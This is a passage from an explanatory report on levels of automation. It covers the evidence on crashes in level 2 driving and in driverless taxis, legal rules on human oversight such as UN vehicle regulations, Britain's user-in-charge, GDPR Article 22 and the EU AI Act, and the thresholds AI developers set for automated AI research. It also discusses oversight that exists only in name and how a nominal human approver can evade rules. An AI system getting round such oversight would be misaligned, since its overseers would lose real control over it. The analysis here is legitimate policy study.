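Neither car braked. In both cases the car in front had just swerved around the obstacle, although in Philadelphia that car then hit a barrier. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had time to react, and listed over-reliance on BlueCruise among the causes. It also found that the cars' emergency braking probably couldn't handle a stationary car at night at such speeds. It calculated that a car that starts braking hard 146 feet from the obstacle slows from 74 mph to 39 mph before impact. This lowers the risk of serious or fatal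 injury from about 76% to below 1%.

Other manufacturers have similar weaknesses. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated 14 level 2 systems on how well they keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. One was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD were all rated poor, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024). To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both gaze and hands and escalate its warnings. Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn't Making Drivers Safer, Report Says* notes that even the best system, from Lexus, was only marginal at monitoring the driver. The ratings assess safeguards rather than crashes, and Tesla has updated its software since IIHS tested the 2023 versions.

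Keeping a driver's eyes on the road doesn't solve every problem, because an attentive driver can see fog but can't tell when low sun has blinded a camera. In October 2024 NHTSA began to investigate FSD crashes in poor visibility, and in March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. NHTSA's summary lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the case covers about 3.2 million cars and that NHTSA suspects Tesla of under-reporting such crashes. According to Strong's *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*, the agency wants to know whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and warns the driver early enough.

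NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in October 2025 into reports of FSD running red lights, and CBT News lists it among the agency's active cases. An engineering analysis could lead NHTSA to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics, but it is not a finding of a defect. WardsAuto reports that NHTSA's defects office has also investigated the BlueCruise crashes.

### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Waymo, whose taxis do not rely on a driver's attention, has the strongest crash record of any automated car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the kinds of crashes driverless cars have, reviews the company's published comparisons with human drivers. The most recent, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's taxis had 96% fewer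 crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly less frequent.

Insurance records support the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues that compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. When the comparison was limited to recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference. The injury figure is based on only two claims, compared with the 26 predicted by the benchmark. Even if the benchmark is exact, the true reduction in injury claims could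 be from about 72% to 99%.

Waymo staff wrote or co-wrote both studies. The results depend on the human benchmark, which researchers must partly estimate because people often don't report minor crashes, whereas driverless car companies have to report many of them. The size of the benefit also depends on which crashes are counted. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

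*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids part of the difficulty by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, their share of all crashes shrinks, and this is visible without mileage data. The study reports that the two approaches give results in the same direction, but the mix can't show whether crashes fell overall.

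Even Waymo's mileage is too low for firm conclusions about deaths. US roads have roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have two or three deaths in the 200 million miles that Waymo had reached by February 2026. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that in 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars because of a software fault that made them hit gates, chains and other barriers.

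Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors on board and later removed them from some cars. The published figures don't allow a comparison of cars with and without monitors, which might have been a direct test of supervision. Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin by January 2026, two of them with minor injuries, and 17 by mid-May, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Robotaxi Rear-Ended While Stopped at Stop Sign, NHTSA Filing Shows*. In the most recent crash, a pickup truck ran into a stationary robotaxi with a monitor on board.

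In at least two other crashes, a person was driving remotely. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes how a monitor asked for help and a remote operator took control, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both count as robotaxi crashes, although the human intervention seems to have caused them.

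Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Nobody can calculate a crash rate from that count without the mileage, and even with it, so few crashes would leave the true rate uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

### Is the middle of the scale dangerous?

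No study here shows that level 2 driving causes more crashes than both ordinary and driverless driving on the same roads, as it would if the middle of the scale were dangerous in itself. Cicchino found no significant increase in crashes among cars with level 2 systems, although her data couldn't rule out an increase while the systems were on.

The investigations are good evidence that drivers stop watching the road and that people die as a result. They can't show how often this happens, because investigators choose which crashes to study and never see the trips on which a system kept a tired driver in her lane. Some of the drivers in these crashes might also have crashed without automation. The Philadelphia driver, for example, had been drinking and was speeding.

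Waymo's record doesn't settle the question either. Its taxis have no driver, but they also differ from a Ford with BlueCruise in their sensors, software, the places they drive and the staff who support them. A Waymo with an attentive person at the wheel might be just as safe as one without.

Level 2 systems do not seem to have shown the safety benefit that people expected. It is well established that particular designs are dangerous, such as a monitor that a brief glance can reset, but not that level 2 driving is dangerous on average. Drivers' beliefs add to the concern. In a survey the NTSB cites, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their level 2 system as fully self-driving.

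Better data would be fairly easy to collect. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report how many miles people drive with these systems on, but NHTSA has not done so. A manufacturer could get stronger evidence by making its system available to consenting owners only in randomly chosen months, then comparing all their motorway crashes in the months with and without it. About 300 crashes in each set of months would usually be enough to detect a 20% difference in the crash rate.

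## How laws and safety rules use levels of automation

The automated share of a journey can take any value up to 100%, but the law has to settle who must brake when a child runs into the road. A court can split the damages after a crash, for example 70% to the manufacturer and 30% to the driver, but nobody can split the duty to brake in advance, because each party might leave it to the other. Lawmakers therefore set sharp boundaries on a continuous scale. Some base them on who is driving, and others on whether a person took part in a decision or how much oversight a system needs. AI developers have also set some for themselves, based on a system's measured effect.

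### Who is driving

Two UN regulations for approving cars divide driving systems roughly where SAE separates level 2 from level 3. Regulation 157 covers level 3 automated lane keeping systems. Such a system drives "instead of the driver" and must manage every situation, including failures, according to the text hosted by MarkLines, an automotive information service. When it needs the driver to take over again, it must switch off anything the driver is watching on the car's screens, and it must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the UN's vehicle forum later adopted an amendment that raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h.

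UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which are level 2, so the driver stays responsible however much the system does. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed changes that let these cars start a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC, a European road safety group that considers the change risky, explains in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) that drivers may have their hands off the wheel on motorways but not on other roads. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a car that overtakes only with the driver's approval is at level 5 and one that overtakes unless the driver stops it is at level 6 or 7, but the driver's legal role is the same in both cases.

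The two regulations give carmakers another reason, besides cost and liability, to stay at level 2. The market analyst S&P Global explains that a country has to write Regulation 157 into national law before anyone can use a level 3 system on its roads, and only a few countries, such as Germany, have done so. A carmaker can sell an approved level 2 system much more widely.

An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would strengthen monitoring of inattentive drivers and require manufacturers to submit reports. These reports would be most useful if they included the distance driven with the system on and how often drivers corrected it. The driver has the same legal role whether a system needs correcting every 50 km or every 5,000 km, but the more reliable system may be harder to supervise, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

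China's mandatory standard for level 2 systems also leaves the driver in charge. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper, reported that the draft was open for comment for one week in April 2026. The final version keeps the planned start date of 1 January 2027. The standard covers data recording, instructions and user training as well as the system's functions (Xinhua, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). Its requirements for detecting the driver's state are more detailed than those in Regulation 171, according to Beijing News (2026). Comparing how often drivers look away before and after the training would help to show whether it works.

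### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a two-part test for whether a car is self-driving. The maker must intend the car to travel without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in immediately. The car must also be able to do this safely and legally in the places and conditions specified in its authorisation. A prototype taxi with a safety monitor ready to brake can be level 4 under SAE's standard, which is based only on the maker's intention, but it is not travelling autonomously under the Act.

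An authorised feature may need a *user-in-charge*, who is in the car and in a position to take control but isn't driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives, within limits.

| Moment of the alleged offence | Position of the user-in-charge |
|---|---|
| The feature is driving | Immune |
| The car has asked her to take over, and her time to respond has not run out | Still immune |
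| Her time has run out, and she has not taken over | Not immune, unless the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with her lack of response |
| She has taken control | Responsible as the driver, except for what the car caused earlier, if she drives as a careful and competent driver would |

Suppose a self-driving car asks its user-in-charge to take over at 14:10:00 and gives her ten seconds. She commits no offence if the car breaks the speed limit at 14:10:08, but she may if it does so at 14:10:12. To claim immunity, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the ten seconds had not run out, which would be very hard without the car's records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore treats access to this data as one of the most significant issues for insurers. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls or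 her own condition, so being drunk can still be an offence while the car drives.

The Act requires that the driver have enough time to prepare and take control, but it does not give a number of seconds. That number could be based on takeover records. If drivers respond to 99.9% of requests within ten seconds and a fleet makes 100,000 requests a month, the cars must still deal safely with the 100 requests a month that drivers don't respond to in time.

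For journeys that need no user-in-charge, the Act allows the government to license operators, who would be responsible for detecting and responding to problems. The government aims to implement the whole Act in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*. Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from the industry association techUK, explains that the draft requires vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent driver and describes behaviour instead of setting numerical targets. China's rules for levels 3 and 4 use a similar benchmark, a qualified and attentive driver, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*.

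Avoiding numbers at this stage is sensible, because a car would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the US average. Crash and intervention records can test the benchmark properly only once many cars are on the road.

### What a carmaker may call its system

A rule that makes the driver responsible works badly if the product's name suggests that she isn't. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Tesla to an administrative court over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla used for level 2 systems. According to Electrek, the judge wrote that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of ambiguity, and that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was "actually, unambiguously false".

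The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) adopted the findings but softened the penalty. The agency put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and said it would suspend the dealer licence only if Tesla did not address its use of the word "Autopilot" within 60 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing, having already changed the other feature's name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) therefore announced in February that the agency would not suspend Tesla's licences. Tesla sued that month to reverse the ruling. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026), it argued that nobody could buy or use either feature without seeing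 repeated statements that the car was not autonomous.

Britain instead reserves eight marketing terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", for vehicles with official authorisation or listing, according to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect on 7 January 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's guide *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026), and the maximum penalty is two years in prison. A separate offence covers other marketing that is likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself.

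Tesla's names could get opposite results under the two approaches. California accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", but the name contains a term on Britain's list, so using it to sell an unauthorised car there would apparently be an offence. "Autopilot", which California rejected, is not on the list, so a British prosecutor would have to show that it was likely to confuse people. Researchers could test whether either name confuses buyers by showing it to half of a group and a plainer name to the rest, then asking everyone whether a driver may read while the system is on.

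### When a person only confirms the score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

Companies may try to use the word "solely" to evade Article 22. The article applies if a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, but if an employee glances at the refusal and clicks "confirm", the bank could argue that it doesn't. European data protection authorities rejected this argument in their guidance on the article. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. In April 2023 the Amsterdam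 Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber when it considered the staff's review of some automated decisions to block drivers' accounts little more than symbolic.

The European Court of Justice extended the article further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay, and the banks decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants would have a gap in their protection, because the bank that refuses them usually can't explain how SCHUFA reached the score.

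On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the bank's process would be at level 4 or 5, since a person makes the final choice. The Court cared about how much the machine's output determined that choice, which the scale does not measure.

It didn't say how strong the reliance has to be, and counting refusals isn't enough to measure it. Suppose a bank refuses 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. The staff may be following the score, or they may be reading each file and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by having other staff judge the same files without the score. If they refuse 950, the score makes little difference, but if they refuse 600, it changes the outcome for at least 380 people. The bank could also check how long staff spend on each file, since ten seconds is too short to assess a loan application.

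### How much oversight is enough

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" but sets no numbered levels. The phrase mainly excludes software that does nothing without a person's direct involvement. A chatbot and a warehouse robot can both qualify as AI systems, and the legal duties that apply to them depend mostly on what people use them for.

The Act is strictest about "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A system used in these areas can still avoid the high-risk duties if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it only sorts documents. This exception resembles the SCHUFA test, but a system that profiles people can never use it.

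Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys.

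For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person misses 20% of false matches and they work independently, both will miss only 4%. If the second person copies the first person's answer half of the time, both will miss 12%. A police force could check which figure is closer to the truth by logging both answers before the reviewers see each other's.

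The US Department of Defense uses an even more flexible standard. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every target, so the human judgement may consist of deciding when, where and against what kind of target to activate the weapon. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use.

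The flexibility makes sense because a ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for someone to approve each shot. But an outsider can't easily check whether judgement is "appropriate", and having an operator present doesn't guarantee much judgement. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Exercises could measure how often operators stop an attack on the wrong target as the time to decide gets shorter. If they stop 90% of such attacks with a minute to decide but 30% with five seconds, the five-second approval would be hard to call appropriate judgement.

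### Lines based on the pace of research

AI developers have set themselves thresholds for automated AI research that don't depend on who approves what. Anthropic introduced one in October 2024 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The threshold is met if AI progress in one year equals two years of average progress from 2018 to 2024. The company measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and estimated past growth at about 35 times a year. The threshold therefore corresponds to growth of more than 1,000 times (35 × 35) in one year.

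OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets a higher threshold for its most serious category. One sign of reaching it would be that models improve by a full generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

A test of this kind is hard to satisfy or evade by adding a person who clicks "approve", because it measures the result. It is also late, because the models that doubled the pace may have been in use for months before a company has observed the change long enough to be sure of it. Anthropic's threshold also allows projections, which could give more warning but are easier to dispute.

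METR's estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the baseline pace, so even the best outside evidence can't clearly show whether the company is above or below a threshold of 2. METR also used a later baseline than the threshold does. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.5 times as fast as the 2018 to 2024 average, its range corresponds to about 2 to 4.5 times the older pace.

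Records of human effort would help to explain a change in pace. If the pace doubled while a company tripled its computing power, AI might have contributed little. AI would be a more likely cause if computing power and staff numbers had hardly changed. The hours people spend on each experiment might also start to fall well before the pace doubles, which would give the company more time to prepare.

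### When oversight is only nominal

All rules that depend on a person's role have the same weakness, because the person may be unable to do what the rule requires. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if she had little control over what happened.

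The Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg fits this description fairly well. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the employee in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's argument doesn't make the employee innocent, but if it is right, it is odd that only she faced criminal charges for an arrangement that others had designed.

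City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in Jiangxi in October 2025 in which a car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down lorry, and a family of three died. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and the official report named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes. If an investigation stops at the driver's errors, the manufacturer has less reason to find out why the car missed the lorry. The outlet expects China's new standards to make carmakers share legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4, but that would not change the driver's responsibility at level 2.

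Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, and that requiring it makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. The experiments on people who supervise automation support much of this, but they also show that design and training affect how well people do it.

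Defenders of human oversight can reply that its failures often come from vague duties. A law could specify how much time reviewers get, how they train, what authority they have and what evidence would show that they catch errors. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 1,000 claims a week as possible fraud, and one employee reviews them all in a 35-hour week, which gives her about two minutes for each. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the agency needs about ten reviewers, and a rule requiring 20 minutes would make the shortage obvious. Each reviewer would also need permission to clear a claim without asking a manager, and a manager who didn't count cleared claims against her.

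Time alone proves little, because she could leave a file open while doing something else. The agency could test her better by planting claims that the software had wrongly flagged and counting how many she clears. If she clears 45 out of 50, her true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The agency should also count the correctly flagged claims that she clears by mistake, or she could pass by clearing everything.

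Green's own proposal is close to this reply. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans, and then to submit its case to public review. The two differ when the evidence is bad. If trained reviewers with enough time still miss half of the planted errors, more detailed duties won't protect the claimants, and the agency should fix the software or stop using it.
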